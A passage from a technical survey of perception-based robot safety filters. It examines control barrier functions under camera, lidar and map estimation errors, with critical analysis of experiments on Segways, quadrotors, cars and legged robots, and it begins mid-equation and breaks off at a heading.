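ε(L_F + L_κ) + εL_G‖u‖ ≤ kλc.

L_κ is at least kλ, so ε can never exceed c, however strong the motors are. The filter cannot choose a direction if the camera images don't show whether the Segway leans too far forwards or too far backwards. The actual limit on ε is lower than c because the torque's effect on the Segway's pitch varies with the pitch. This makes L_G greater than zero, which adds a penalty for strong corrections. The paper's appendix derives the exact limit for the pair of conditions.

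### How densely the training images must cover the safe set

The tolerable error can serve as a specification for the training data. To use it that way, Dean and colleagues need a formula for how the error of the learned function depends on those data. They assume that at a state x it is at most

ℓγ + σ/√N(x),

where N(x) is the number of training images taken at states within a radius γ of x. The term ℓγ allows for the fact that those images show slightly different states. The other term is the effect of noise in the labels, which averages out as the number of images grows. Requiring the total to stay below ε̄(x) gives

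N(x) > σ² / (ε̄(x) − ℓγ)²,

provided that ℓγ is smaller than ε̄(x).

Suppose ℓ = 1, σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.1. Where the filter can tolerate an error of 0.2, more than 25 training images must lie within the radius. Where it can tolerate only 0.15, more than 100 must. Spreading images evenly over the safe set therefore puts more than necessary where the filter tolerates larger errors and may leave too few elsewhere. Dean and colleagues recommend sampling unevenly, following the formula.

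The formula is based on a simple estimator that averages the labels of all training images that resemble the new one. The paper adapts an existing result that bounds this estimator's error with high probability at any one fixed image. A safety guarantee requires a bound that holds for all images at once, and the paper calls this extension "nontrivial".

The result also requires a distance measure between images under which a small movement of the robot causes a proportionately small change. Pixel-by-pixel distance doesn't meet this requirement when edges are perfectly sharp, as in the example of the black disk on a white background. With the slight blur of a real camera, the constant ℓ exists but may be very large, so γ must be small and the images must be close together.

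### The simulated Segway

In the simulation, both wheels received the same torque, so the Segway could move only forwards and backwards. A simple controller, which did not have to be safe, computed a desired torque. Two filters for correcting that torque were compared from the same starting state: an ordinary quadratic program that treated the estimate as exact, and the cone program with ε = 0.2. For a pitch angle in radians, 0.2 is about 11 degrees.

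Dean and colleagues first introduced an artificial error by subtracting 0.2 from every pitch measurement. The Segway left the safe set with the ordinary filter but stayed inside with the robust one. A constant offset is a severe test because it always makes one of the two limits look further away than it is, whereas random errors partly cancel. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) similarly tests another simulated Segway with errors that always place the estimate deeper inside the safe set than the true state.

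In the second test, a virtual camera in a fixed position took 15 images of the Segway per second, and a learned function estimated the position and pitch from each one. The function was a *kernel ridge regression*, which compares a new image with every training image and combines their labels according to the similarities. The training set was 800 images at evenly spaced positions and pitches. Their labels came from the Segway's simulated motion sensor, with added random noise of standard deviation 0.1, as if an engineer were calibrating the camera with a cheap sensor.

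As with the artificial error, the Segway left the safe set under the ordinary filter and stayed inside it under the robust one. The robust filter succeeded even though the largest error in the state estimate was slightly higher in its run, at 0.201 compared with 0.183 in the ordinary run.

The reported error of 0.201 exceeds the 0.2 that the filter assumed, so on the reported figures the theorem doesn't strictly cover the run that stayed safe. The excess is tiny and may not have affected the barriers, which depend on pitch and pitch rate, whereas the reported error is for the state estimate, which includes position. The appendix plots the errors on held-out images and derives the tolerable error ε̄ for the two barriers, but it does not prove that the learned function stays within 0.2. Dean and colleagues report that the errors stayed below ε̄, which concerns whether a permitted action exists.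 For that action to be safe, the error must also stay within the 0.2 assumed by the filter.

Two other parts of the experiment are less strict than the theorem requires. They chose the regression settings to minimise the average error, although safety depends on the largest error. They also estimated the Lipschitz constants from the steepest slope between neighbouring points on a grid, which can make the constants, and therefore the penalties, too small. They ran each filter only once in the camera test, so the experiment shows that the extra margin can prevent a safety violation, but not how often it would.

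### Does an image determine the state?

Dean and colleagues rely on an exact function q that recovers the state from any image. In their simulation, such a function exists for the position and pitch because the camera is outside the vehicle and films all of it. Both barriers also depend on the pitch rate, which a single frame doesn't show, so it must come from another source, such as a gyroscope.

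The safety proof uses only the bound ε, not q, so ambiguity in the image adds to the error that ε must cover. If two states a distance D apart produce the same image, the learned function gives them the same estimate, which must be at least D/2 away from one of them, so ε must be at least D/2. A Segway passing through upright looks the same whether it is falling forwards or backwards, and D is then the difference between the two pitch rates. On a street where a parked van may hide a child, ε has to cover both possibilities, and the filter would probably have to stop the vehicle for every van.

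The condition on training data does depend on q. When two different states give the same image, taking more photographs of both doesn't help, because the image has two different labels and averaging them gives a state between the two. Dean and colleagues list such cases as future work and suggest estimators that combine measurements over time, such as the Kalman filter.

They also assume that the state alone determines the image, which a simulator can guarantee. Outdoors, a passing cloud can change the image while the Segway stands still, so an error bound measured in sunshine may not hold in the shade.

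### A real Segway and a two-metre limit

In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) reported the first hardware experiment with the method. They drove a modified commercial Segway towards a wall of yellow boxes at up to 1 m/s and required its position to stay below 2 m. Commercial software estimated the position by combining images from a camera on the Segway with inertial measurements. Wheel encoders and an inertial sensor supplied the speed, pitch and pitch rate. The Segway therefore balanced using these sensors rather than camera images, and an error in the camera-based position estimate affected only where it stopped.

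The remaining distance, 2 − x, is not a valid barrier because a Segway brakes by leaning back, which first requires its wheels to move ahead of its body. Ames and colleagues had earlier kept a real Segway's pitch within 15 degrees of upright by fitting a polynomial barrier to a safe set. Cosner and colleagues instead used an emergency manoeuvre. At every update, the computer simulated one second of a standard balancing controller from the current state. It checked that the Segway would stay short of 2 m throughout and end in a region from which the same controller is guaranteed to keep it upright.

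They turned this requirement into several barriers and added the measurement-robust penalties to each. The resulting cone program had five unknowns and ran 250 times a second on the Segway's own computer, with the torque limited to 20 newton-metres in either direction.

The value of ε, 0.4 m, came from comparing the camera's position estimates with those of a motion-capture system, which tracks markers with external cameras. In simulation, with an estimate always 0.4 m short of the true position, the Segway crossed the 2 m limit after 3 seconds under the ordinary filter but never under the robust one. On the real Segway, the ordinary filter kept the estimated position below the limit, but the true position passed it after 6.7 seconds. With the robust filter, both positions stayed below the limit.

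The camera's software estimates position from a sequence of images, so its errors can build up, and the same place may give different estimates on different runs. This doesn't fit the assumption that the error is a function of the state. The proof's central inequality still holds as long as the error never exceeds 0.4 m, but that figure came from test runs, and the theory doesn't rule out a larger error on a longer drive.

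The Segway also did not use the images to locate the boxes. The filter treated the limit as a fixed coordinate, so it had the same weakness as a barrier based on a floor plan.

The allowance also reduces the space a robot can use. By the same calculation as for the wall robot, ε = 0.4 m makes a robot stop up to 0.8 m short of its limit, depending on which way the estimate errs, and that is a large part of a 2 m run. The Caltech thesis *Dynamic Safety Under Uncertainty* says that robust methods for bounded errors often lead to highly conservative behaviour. Taylor's *Robust Safety-Critical Control* (2023) describes a way to adjust the robustness of a barrier-based controller through preference-based learning, in which people compare runs and the computer searches for settings they prefer. Settings below the values in the theorem may well work better in practice, but the proof doesn't cover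 them.

### Barrier layers in driving networks

*BarrierNet* (2021) introduced a barrier-based safety filter that serves as the last layer of the neural network that drives the car. The layer solves a quadratic program. Small changes in the program's coefficients usually change its solution smoothly, so gradient descent can train the earlier layers through it. The network can also learn how cautious the barrier should be. For each input, it outputs positive numbers that multiply κ, and larger numbers let the car approach a limit faster.

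Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, attached this layer to a network that takes images from a car's front camera. The barrier needs a state, so the network's middle layers estimate the car's speed, steering angle, heading and distance from the lane centre, along with how far ahead the obstacle is and how far to the side. The last layer inserts these estimates into a model of the car and a barrier that is positive outside a disc around the obstacle, then outputs acceleration and steering rate. The network learned to match both the true states and the actions of an expert controller that had access to them. It trained on about 400,000 images from a simulator that generates new views from real driving footage.

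Nothing in this design corresponds to ε. Xiao and colleagues describe collision avoidance as guaranteed, but the barrier layer enforces its condition at the inferred state, which can differ from the car's true state. In simulated tests, the car crashed in 53% of runs without the layer, 28% with it, and 3% when the layer was given the true state. Exact states therefore removed about nine in ten of the crashes that remained with the layer in place. The researchers attribute the last 3% to mismatches between the car and its model and to what happens between updates.

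The most damaging errors were in the obstacle's estimated sideways position. A large error can place the obstacle on the wrong side of the car, and the barrier then steers the car towards it. A modest margin around the estimate would not help, because the car would still turn the wrong way.

Xiao and colleagues also drove a full-sized car on a snowy test road. For safety, they mostly used virtual obstacles, drawn into the camera images using precise satellite positioning. Only a few tests used a real parked car. In the runs they show, the barrier layer kept the car farther from obstacles and corrected a steering command that would have led to a collision. They compare individual trajectories and give no crash rate for the real car. For future work, they propose having the network output how uncertain its state estimates are.

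## When the bound on perception error fails

A measurement-robust barrier protects a robot only while the error in its state estimate stays within ε. In *"Provably Safe" in the Wild*, Ho, Shih and colleagues (2020) tested a barrier controller outdoors on a quadrotor that estimated its state from camera images. The controller failed to maintain safety in 4 of 16 flights. Sixteen flights are too few to give a reliable failure rate, and the result is consistent with any rate from 7% to 52%.

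Ho and colleagues name three main causes: a sudden error in the state estimate, outside disturbances that the controller didn't account for, and a delay in the quadrotor's response to commanded accelerations. Each breaks a different assumption of the safety theorem. After a sudden estimation error, the filter checks the barrier condition at a state the quadrotor isn't in. An outside disturbance, such as a gust of wind, makes the model of the dynamics wrong. A delay makes the quadrotor carry out the required action too late. At 5 m/s, a delay of 0.2 s takes it a metre further before it starts to brake.

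The measurement-robust condition does not account for wind or delay. Setting ε to 1 m would cover a sudden estimation error of that size, but the quadrotor would have to keep a larger margin for the whole flight, including the long stretches when its estimate is good.

### Margins that grow on unfamiliar images

One remedy is to estimate the error during operation and widen the margin only when necessary. Cosner, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Online Learning for Safety-Critical Control using Stereo Vision*, tried this on a four-legged robot that had to stay to the left of a yellow line. With the ordinary barrier condition, the robot crossed the line because of errors in its stereo vision. A robust condition kept it safe but was conservative, while a margin based on online uncertainty estimates kept it safe and was less conservative. Cosner and colleagues warn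 that training indoors or on synthetic images often doesn't carry over to the outdoors.

Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, deal with images unlike any in the training data. A network still outputs a state estimate for such an image, and the estimate may be far worse than any error the engineers measured. Their filter therefore calculates an uncertainty score for each new image or lidar scan. They tried two ways of calculating it:

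- A *deep ensemble* consists of five networks with the same design, trained from different random starting points. The score is the variance of their estimates, so it is high when the networks disagree.
- *SCOD* needs only one trained network. It stores a compressed record of how the network's outputs on the training data depend on its internal weights. A new image scores high if its output depends on the weights in a way that doesn't match this record.

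Yun and Azizan convert scores to errors in metres using calibration data for which they know the true states. For each component of the state, they divide each error by the corresponding score and keep the largest ratio. During operation, their method multiplies these ratios by the score of the new image y and combines the results into a single margin ε(y). The filter then enforces the measurement-robust condition with ε(y) in place of a constant ε. Dean and colleagues' theorem still guarantees safety whenever ε(y) is at least as large as the error.

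The first experiment simulated a small racing car with lidar. A network estimated the distance and direction of a single obstacle, and the barrier kept the car from pointing at a circle drawn around the obstacle. The network had trained on round obstacles with radii of 0.1 to 0.5 m, but the test obstacles were squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 m. The nominal policy drove straight toward a goal behind the obstacle. Each filter controlled the car in 1,000 runs.

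| Filter, on unfamiliar obstacles | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Adaptive margin, SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Adaptive margin, deep ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

The ensemble was slightly better at recognising unfamiliar scans, but its margins were too wide to be practical. The reported calibration figures imply that both methods allow for a distance error of 16 to 18 cm on an average familiar scan. On unfamiliar scans, SCOD's score was about 2.5 times as high, which gives a margin of roughly 40 cm, while the ensemble's was often at least ten times as high, which gives 1.8 m or more. One likely reason is that the ensemble's score is a variance, so the margin grows ninefold when the disagreement between the networks triples.

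SCOD's margins were usually too small, which makes its success harder to explain. The true distance lay within the margin in only 20.58% of time steps, and the true direction in 54.35%, so the theorem didn't apply for most of the driving. Yet the car never hit anything. The penalties use worst-case Lipschitz constants, which may have made up for some of the shortfall, and an error that places the obstacle too close does no harm. Yun and Azizan describe their assurances as empirical. They didn't test a filter with a fixed margin, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from adapting the margin and how much from having one at all.

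In the second experiment, a simulated four-legged robot used colour images from a camera on its head. The network had been trained on a sphere in high-contrast scenes, and the unfamiliar setting had a cube in a washed-out scene meant to resemble dense fog. The nominal policy was designed to cause a collision. Over 100 trials, the robot with the ordinary filter collided in 2% of runs in the familiar setting and 97% in the unfamiliar one. With either adaptive filter, it never collided. But the robot had no goal to reach, so a filter that kept it still would have scored equally well.

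The method still assumes that the score rises with the error. When the network is wrong but its uncertainty score is low, the filter applies a narrow margin. Even the calibration data included samples with very low scores but appreciable errors. These samples made the largest ratio of error to score so big that Yun and Azizan removed every sample whose score was more than one standard deviation from the mean, about 15% of the total. When they widened the cut-off to five standard deviations, the share of SCOD runs that reached the goal fell from 96.1% to 28.3%. Removing the samples makes the filter usable, but it also discards evidence of confident errors, which the filter is least able to handle.

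### Conformal calibration

*Conformal calibration* replaces the worst-case bound with one that holds with a known probability. Suppose an engineer has 99 images that the network didn't train on and knows the true state for each. She calculates the network's error on each image and takes the 95th smallest error as her bound. The error on a new image will stay within this bound with a probability of at least 95%.

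This is because, if the new image is no different in kind from the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all the errors are sorted from smallest to largest. The error stays within the bound if its rank is 95 or lower, which has a probability of 95%. Ties can only raise this probability. In general, with n held-out errors and a permitted failure probability δ, the bound is the held-out error at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. If that position is greater than n, there is no finite bound. A 95% bound therefore needs at least 19 held-out errors, and with exactly 19 it equals the largest of them. A 99.9% bound needs at least 999.

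The argument works for any network and any distribution of errors, provided the 100 errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution meet this condition, but the errors on 99 consecutive frames from one drive and a frame from next week do not, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and tend to have nearly identical errors.

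Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, use this method to find ε for a measurement-robust barrier when the sensor is noisy. They place a grid over the state space. At each grid state, they collect many noisy measurements, for example from a simulator, and calculate a conformal bound. They then take the largest of these bounds and add an allowance for states between grid points:

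ε = largest bound on the grid + (L_p L_q + 1) · d.

Here d is the greatest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, and L_p and L_q are the Lipschitz constants of the sensor and the network. Moving the robot by d changes the measurement by at most L_p d, and therefore the estimate by at most L_p L_q d. The true state also moves by d, so the allowance is (1 + L_p L_q)d. If L_p L_q is 5 and d is 1 cm, the allowance is 6 cm. For a camera that sees sharp edges, L_p may be so large that the grid has to be extremely fine.

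The robot also moves between measurements. Yang and colleagues therefore use a margin Δ in the barrier condition that is larger than the perception error bound ε, and take a new measurement before the robot can travel a distance of Δ − ε. With ε = 10 cm, Δ = 15 cm and a top speed of 1 m/s, the filter needs a new measurement every 0.05 s. A larger Δ allows more time between measurements but permits fewer actions.

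The guarantee weakens as the run gets longer. If each interval is safe with probability 1 − δ, the proof guarantees that all m intervals are safe with probability at least (1 − δ)^m. At 20 measurements a second, a ten-second run has 200 intervals, so with δ = 0.05 this lower bound is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. To be 95% sure that the whole run is safe, the engineer needs δ of about 0.00026, which requires roughly 3,900 measurements at every grid state. Yang and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated car with lidar and three state variables.

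### How a filter can undo its own calibration

A safety filter changes what the robot does and therefore which images it sees. Suppose the network's error exceeds the bound on 2% of images taken near the middle of a lane and on 32% of those taken near the edge. If 90% of the calibration images come from the middle, the overall rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%, as intended. But if the nominal policy keeps steering towards the edge and the filter keeps stopping it there, so that half the images come from the edge, the rate rises to 17%, even though the camera and network haven't changed.

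The 95% figure was an average over all the calibration images and did not apply separately to those taken near the limit. But a barrier filter intervenes mainly near the limit, where a larger error is most dangerous and where careful driving produces the fewest calibration images.

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues encountered this problem in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) with a *shield*, a safety filter for systems with a finite number of states and actions. Their example is an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway, with a small simulated robot in place of the aircraft. The 15 safe states combine five sideways positions with three headings, and the aircraft can go straight, left or right. They first construct a shield for perfect perception. In each state, it permits an action if the risk of failing within five steps is at most λ, assuming the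 aircraft takes the best actions afterwards.

Conformal calibration makes the camera network output a set of states that contains the true state with a chosen probability. The shield permits an action only if it would permit that action in every state in the set. If only a left turn is safe in one of those states and only a right turn is safe in another, the shield blocks every action the aircraft could take.

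Scarbro and colleagues calculated the outcomes of runs of up to 30 steps for sets with 95%, 99% and 99.5% coverage. Higher coverage made failure less likely, but it also made the sets larger, and the aircraft got stuck more often. With 95% coverage, the aircraft rarely got stuck and completed its run more often than with a simpler shield that treated the network's single best guess as exact, but with 99% or 99.5% coverage it completed its run less often than with the simpler shield.

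The safety proof assumes perfect perception, and even then the guarantee is weak over long runs. If the aircraft never gets stuck, the probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is 96% for λ = 0.1 and 30 steps. The desired guarantee hasn't been established for the camera version, because the calibration data come from an aircraft without the shield. The proposed remedy is to collect new data with the shield running, recalibrate, and repeat. Each recalibration changes the shield and therefore the aircraft's behaviour, so it isn't clear that this process converges, and the question is left to future work.

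Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by calibrating at every grid state and using the worst result, so their bound doesn't depend on where the robot spends its time. It still depends on the noise at each state staying the same, which fog or a dirty lens would change. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2025) calibrates the output of object detectors and also reports a guarantee that holds when the states a robot visits shift. For images unlike the calibration data, Yun and Azizan don't claim a conformal guarantee. They adapted a conformal method, but used the largest ratio instead of a percentile because no stated probability would hold on such images.

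### Acting on the riskiest possible state

The margin can also go into the estimate instead of the barrier condition. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) leave a car's controller unchanged and give it a more pessimistic estimate. They build on *perception contracts*, which assign to each true state a set of outputs that the camera software might produce there. The software's real outputs must always fall within this set, and the controller must keep the car safe whichever output in the set it receives.

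Engineers can use a contract to verify a system in advance, but a moving car can't look up the matching set because its true state is unknown. Miao and colleagues therefore reverse the contract, mapping each output to the states that could have produced it. A Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random variables, learns this mapping from data, and sampling it repeatedly gives a set of possible states. The controller then acts as if the car were in the riskiest of these states. If the camera software estimates a gap of 20 m to the car in front and the set runs from 14 to 23 m, the controller receives 14 m.

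They prove that the car stays safe under two main conditions. The set must always contain the true state, and any action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. The second condition suits the gap to the car ahead, since braking hard enough for a 14 m gap is also enough for 20 m. It is doubtful for lane keeping, because cars at the left and right edges of a lane are equally close to leaving it but have to steer in opposite directions. If the set contains both positions, steering for either one could be wrong. A Segway has the same problem if the set contains both forward and backward leans.

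The experiments used a driving simulator in which a car had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car in front. Two widely used networks detected the lane and the other car, and a depth camera supplied distances. Three tracks, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers gave 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all 54 when it received the true values. With the camera software, it was safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios and either collided or left its lane in the 45 with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe (73%) and kept the other nine safe. In the 33 corrected scenarios, the car took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception.

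Miao and colleagues checked the logs of the 12 remaining failures and found that the true state had fallen outside the predicted set. On held-out data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, so the proof's first condition fails in about one case in eleven. Many of those misses must have been harmless, given how many scenarios ended safely.

The 12 failures were also unevenly spread across the three steering controllers, with nine under one, three under another and none under the third, although all three drove the same tracks in the same weather with the same networks. This is probably because each controller takes the car through different positions and headings, and the predicted sets are less reliable for some of these than for others. If so, a test of the camera software with one controller is weak evidence of how safe it is with another.

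### The cost of wide margins

All these methods can keep a robot safe by stopping it from doing its job. Van Dolderen's master's thesis at Delft, which he was due to defend on 4 December 2025, measures this cost and tries to reduce it. Van Dolderen (2025), in *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control*, starts from a measurement-robust filter that uses the largest possible error and the steepest possible slopes everywhere. He makes three changes:

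- The error bound depends on where the robot is, so it is smaller where the sensors give better coverage.
- The Lipschitz constants come from the part of the state space that the robot can reach in its next two steps. The computer estimates them in advance by sampling slopes within each cell of a grid.
- When the robot stops making progress near an obstacle, a supervisor ignores the steepest of the sampled slopes, which narrows the margin, and lowers the robot's speed limit.

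He simulated a square robot, 1 m wide, in a course with six narrowing gaps and in a cluttered room. The robot's position came from fixed beacons, with artificial noise added, rather than from a camera. He measured conservatism by how much wider than the robot's diagonal an opening had to be before the filter let the robot through.

| Filter | Extra width, gaps (m) | Extra width, clutter (m) |
|---|---|---|
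| Measurement-robust baseline | 0.97 | 1.08 |
| With local error bound | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| With all three changes | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The thesis reports the fall from 1.08 to 0.34 m as a 68.5% reduction, based on three runs per filter in each setting. None of the runs ended in a collision. The local error bound alone achieved about nine tenths of the reduction in the cluttered room and four fifths in the gaps. Only the complete method reached the goal, so the other two changes also mattered. The narrowest gap was 1.75 m, which is 0.34 m more than the robot's diagonal, so the gap course didn't test whether the robot could pass through anything tighter.

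The narrower margins weaken the guarantee. Van Dolderen shows that the original theorem still applies if the filter uses the steepest slope in each cell, though sampling can miss that slope. The theorem no longer applies when the supervisor ignores steep slopes, which it does in the tightest gaps. The lower speed limit reduces the danger, but there is no proof that it reduces it enough.

The error can also exceed its bound. The bound is three standard deviations of the noise, which the thesis treats as 99.7% coverage. That figure is right for a single coordinate, but if the errors in two coordinates are independent, the combined error stays within that radius only 98.9% of the time. Where the noise is as large as the bound assumes, a robot that updates its position 50 times a second would have an error beyond the bound about once every two seconds.

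Local margins help only where the estimate is good. When van Dolderen raised the largest standard deviation of the noise from 0.10 to 0.15 m, the robot with all three changes got stuck in the gap course, although its planned path was free of collisions.

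## Predicting distances from lidar, depth cameras and 3D maps

A lidar or depth camera measures how far the surrounding surfaces are from the robot. A barrier against collisions often needs only these distances, so the robot doesn't have to locate itself in the building. Distances are also easier to predict than pixels. If only the robot moves, a 10 cm step forward shifts every measured point 10 cm backward relative to the robot, and a 10-degree turn to the left rotates every point 10 degrees to the right around it.

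For example, suppose a chair leg is 50 cm ahead of the robot and 30 cm to the left, which is 58 cm away in a straight line. After the robot moves 10 cm forward, the leg is 40 cm ahead and still 30 cm to the left, which is 50 cm away. With a required clearance of 20 cm, h falls from 38 to 30 cm. The discrete barrier condition permits this step at α = 0.5, which requires h to be at least 19 cm after the step, but not at α = 0.9, which requires about 34 cm.

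### A barrier on lidar scans

Dawson and colleagues predict the next scan this way for each action their robot might take. The prediction requires only the change in the robot's position and heading. For a wheeled robot, this change depends on the action and not on where the robot is, so the filter works without a state estimate.

Even if the obstacles don't move, the prediction can overestimate the distance to the nearest one, because the robot's step may take it round a corner towards a closer surface that the present scan missed. The prediction can't underestimate the distance if the measurements and the robot's motion are exact, because every shifted point then lies on a real surface. Dawson and colleagues acknowledge that the safety guarantee no longer strictly applies with this approximation, and they suggest adding a margin to the barrier condition.

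They also assume that no obstacle has spikes thinner than the gap between neighbouring laser beams. Their real robot used 32 beams spread over a full circle, so neighbouring beams are about 20 cm apart at a distance of 1 m, and a chair leg can easily stand between them. At a distance of 20 cm, the gap is still 4 cm.

With the sign turned round to match the convention used here, their barrier is

h(scan) = smallest distance − required clearance − learned correction.

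The correction is needed because the distance alone may not be a valid barrier for a given robot. A small network turns each lidar point into 48 numbers, and the encoder takes the maximum of each number over all the points, so their order doesn't matter. A second network computes the correction from these 48 maxima. Dawson and colleagues trained both networks on simulated scans from about 10,000 states. Training penalised values of h with the wrong sign and states where no action could satisfy the controller's conditions. It did not tie h to a particular controller, which they expected to help the barrier work in new places.

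The filter can't use the usual quadratic program because the action enters the robot's own dynamics linearly but enters the dynamics of the observations nonlinearly (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022, *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*). Instead, it predicts the scan for each action in a grid, which it can do for many actions in parallel, and looks for the best action that satisfies the condition.

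### Getting out of dead ends

A robot that only avoids collisions may never reach its goal. Dawson and colleagues therefore train a second function, V, which takes the distance and direction to the goal as inputs. V is a *Lyapunov function*, meaning it is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, and some action always shrinks it by a fixed fraction. Normally, the robot's action at every step must satisfy the barrier condition and shrink V by this fraction.

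The two conditions conflict if the robot drives into a U-shaped obstacle with the goal on the other side. Every action that reduces V would take the robot towards the wall and violate the barrier condition. The robot then records the current values of h and V, drops the condition on V, and starts exploring. It moves at random, but only in ways that keep h close to its recorded value, so it wanders along the obstacle at a roughly constant distance. Once V has fallen a fixed fraction below its recorded value, the robot heads for the goal again. The barrier condition applies in both modes.

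Dawson and colleagues prove that the robot eventually reaches the goal if a safe path exists and both functions are valid. The proof doesn't limit how long this takes, since a random walk may be slow to find the way out. In the 500 simulated scenes, the controller reached the goal almost twice as fast as a policy trained by reinforcement learning. That policy stayed safe in the example they show but couldn't steer precisely enough to pass through the gap in front of the goal.

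On the real robot, the computer chose an action ten times a second but received only five scans a second, so about every other action relied on an old scan. The robot still got out of a trap and avoided an obstacle that someone threw into its path. With its standard software, which builds a map and plans a route through it, the robot got stuck when the obstacle appeared and had to turn on the spot to rebuild the map.

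### Distance as a function of position

Maps make up for this weakness if the robot turns its measurements into a function that gives the distance from any point to the nearest surface. The robot can differentiate this function and use the quadratic program again. The function, called a *signed distance function*, is positive in free space, zero on a surface and negative inside an object. In free space, its gradient, where it exists, has length 1 and points directly away from the nearest surface.

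Das, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *RNBF*, build a function of this kind while the robot drives and use it as the barrier. If p is the robot's position, the barrier condition is

∇h(p) · ṗ ≥ −κ(h(p)).

The left-hand side is the speed at which the robot moves away from the nearest surface, so the condition limits its speed towards that surface to κ(h). This extends the wall robot's condition to walls of any shape. The condition contains no future observation, because the map gives the distance at every nearby position.

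The function is a neural network that takes the coordinates of a point and returns a distance. It has four hidden layers of 256 units and starts with random weights in every new place. A camera supplies colour and depth images, and the computer also needs to know where the camera was for each one. At every update it picks a few stored images, chooses points along the lines of sight of some pixels, and adjusts the network in three ways:

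- The output should match the distance to the nearest measured surface. The training enforces this strictly close to surfaces and more loosely in open space.
- The gradient should point away from that surface.
- The gradient should have length 1, as it does for a true distance.

Das and colleagues took most of this procedure from an earlier mapping method, iSDF, and made two main changes. They remove the floor from the depth images, since the filter would otherwise treat it as an obstacle that the robot is already touching. They also use a different training penalty, a *Huber loss*, for errors near surfaces. In iSDF, a 1 mm error affects training as much as a 10 cm error, so the network reproduces the random noise of a cheap depth camera as bumps on a flat wall. The Huber loss gives less weight to errors below a chosen threshold. A lower threshold removes more noise but can also smooth away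 real detail.

Das and colleagues apply the barrier to a point slightly ahead of a two-wheeled robot's axle, which lets the filter steer round obstacles because this point swings sideways when the robot turns. The axle's midpoint can't move sideways, so turning has no immediate effect on its distance from an obstacle, and a filter that used the midpoint could only brake.

The distance function updates 5 to 15 times a second on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, while the filter runs at least 20 times a second. At its nominal speed of 0.5 m/s, the robot can travel 10 cm between updates when they come only 5 times a second.

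Das and colleagues simulated a hospital with four routes and report figures for one, which the robot drove ten times with each filter. With the learned distances, it never collided, always reached the goal and took 36.7 seconds on average. With the true distances it took 29.0 seconds, so building the map on the way added about a quarter to the time. With the original iSDF map, the robot collided in all ten runs. The floor alone probably explains these failures. Das and colleagues also blame depth noise, but the simulated camera had none. Their evidence for the new penalty is a visual comparison of maps made with a real camera, in which the penalty gives smoother surfaces.

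A real Fetch robot also reached its goals without collisions, around fixed obstacles and some that moved only occasionally. A motion-capture system provided its camera's position. A robot that had to estimate its own position would place some surfaces wrongly on the map, and these tests don't show how much that would matter.

Das and colleagues prove that their function is continuous and differentiable, as the classical theory requires, but a smooth function can still overestimate the distance to a wall by 20 cm. The certificate would also need a bound on the errors in the distance and its gradient, like the ε of a measurement-robust barrier, and they don't derive one.

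### Point clouds and grid maps

A robot can also compute a barrier directly from its latest measurements, without storing a map. De Sa, Kotaru and Sreenath (2024) use *regression*, which means fitting a function to data, to approximate the barrier and its gradient from lidar or depth camera points. Dai, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2024), in *Sailing Through Point Clouds*, also build a barrier from points alone, and they tested it on two four-legged robots. They combined it with a controller that plans further ahead, to keep the robot from getting stuck where the filter and the nominal policy cancel each other out.

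Neither method leaves old obstacles on a map after they have moved. But the filter ignores everything outside the sensor's current view, as Chen, Swann and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Control Barrier Function for Safe Navigation with Online Gaussian Splatting Maps*. A robot turning past a pillar may lose sight of it before its rear wheels have cleared it.

Raja, Prágr and colleagues (2024), in *OGM-CBF*, address this with an *occupancy grid*, a map whose cells each hold the probability that something is there. Cells stay on the map after they leave the camera's view. The computer treats every cell above a chosen probability as an obstacle, calculates the signed distance d from the occupied cells and smooths it. The barrier also depends on which way the robot is facing:

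h = d − s + c · cos θ, with 0 < c ≤ s.

Here θ is the angle between the robot's heading and the direction directly away from the obstacle. With s = c = 0.5 m, a robot facing the obstacle must stay 1 m away, a robot driving alongside it must stay 0.5 m away, and a robot facing away from it may be right next to it. Turning away therefore raises h, so the filter can steer as well as brake.

The exception is when the robot heads straight at a flat wall. A small turn to either side then barely changes cos θ, so the filter can only slow the robot down. Raja and colleagues add blurred, coarser copies of the distance map, each with its own barrier condition. The direction away from the obstacle usually differs a little between these copies and the original map, so the filter can steer the robot to one side.

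Their proof that h is a valid barrier assumes the robot can set its speed and turning rate to zero, because h then stays constant. As with the wall robot that has mass and brakes, this holds only if the robot can stop instantly. Raja and colleagues tested the filter on a small warehouse robot, where instant stopping is a reasonable approximation, and on a large wheel loader, where it is a much stronger assumption.

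Grid maps allow other smooth barriers besides distance. *Online Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions with Local Occupancy Grid Maps* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats h like a steady-state temperature, so the value in each free cell is the average of the values in the neighbouring cells, which rules out sudden jumps. Solving for a 200 by 200 grid takes milliseconds on average. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (Bahati, Bena and Ames, 2025) uses a related equation, Poisson's, to get a barrier that is zero on every occupied surface and positive in the space between.

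### Maps made of Gaussians

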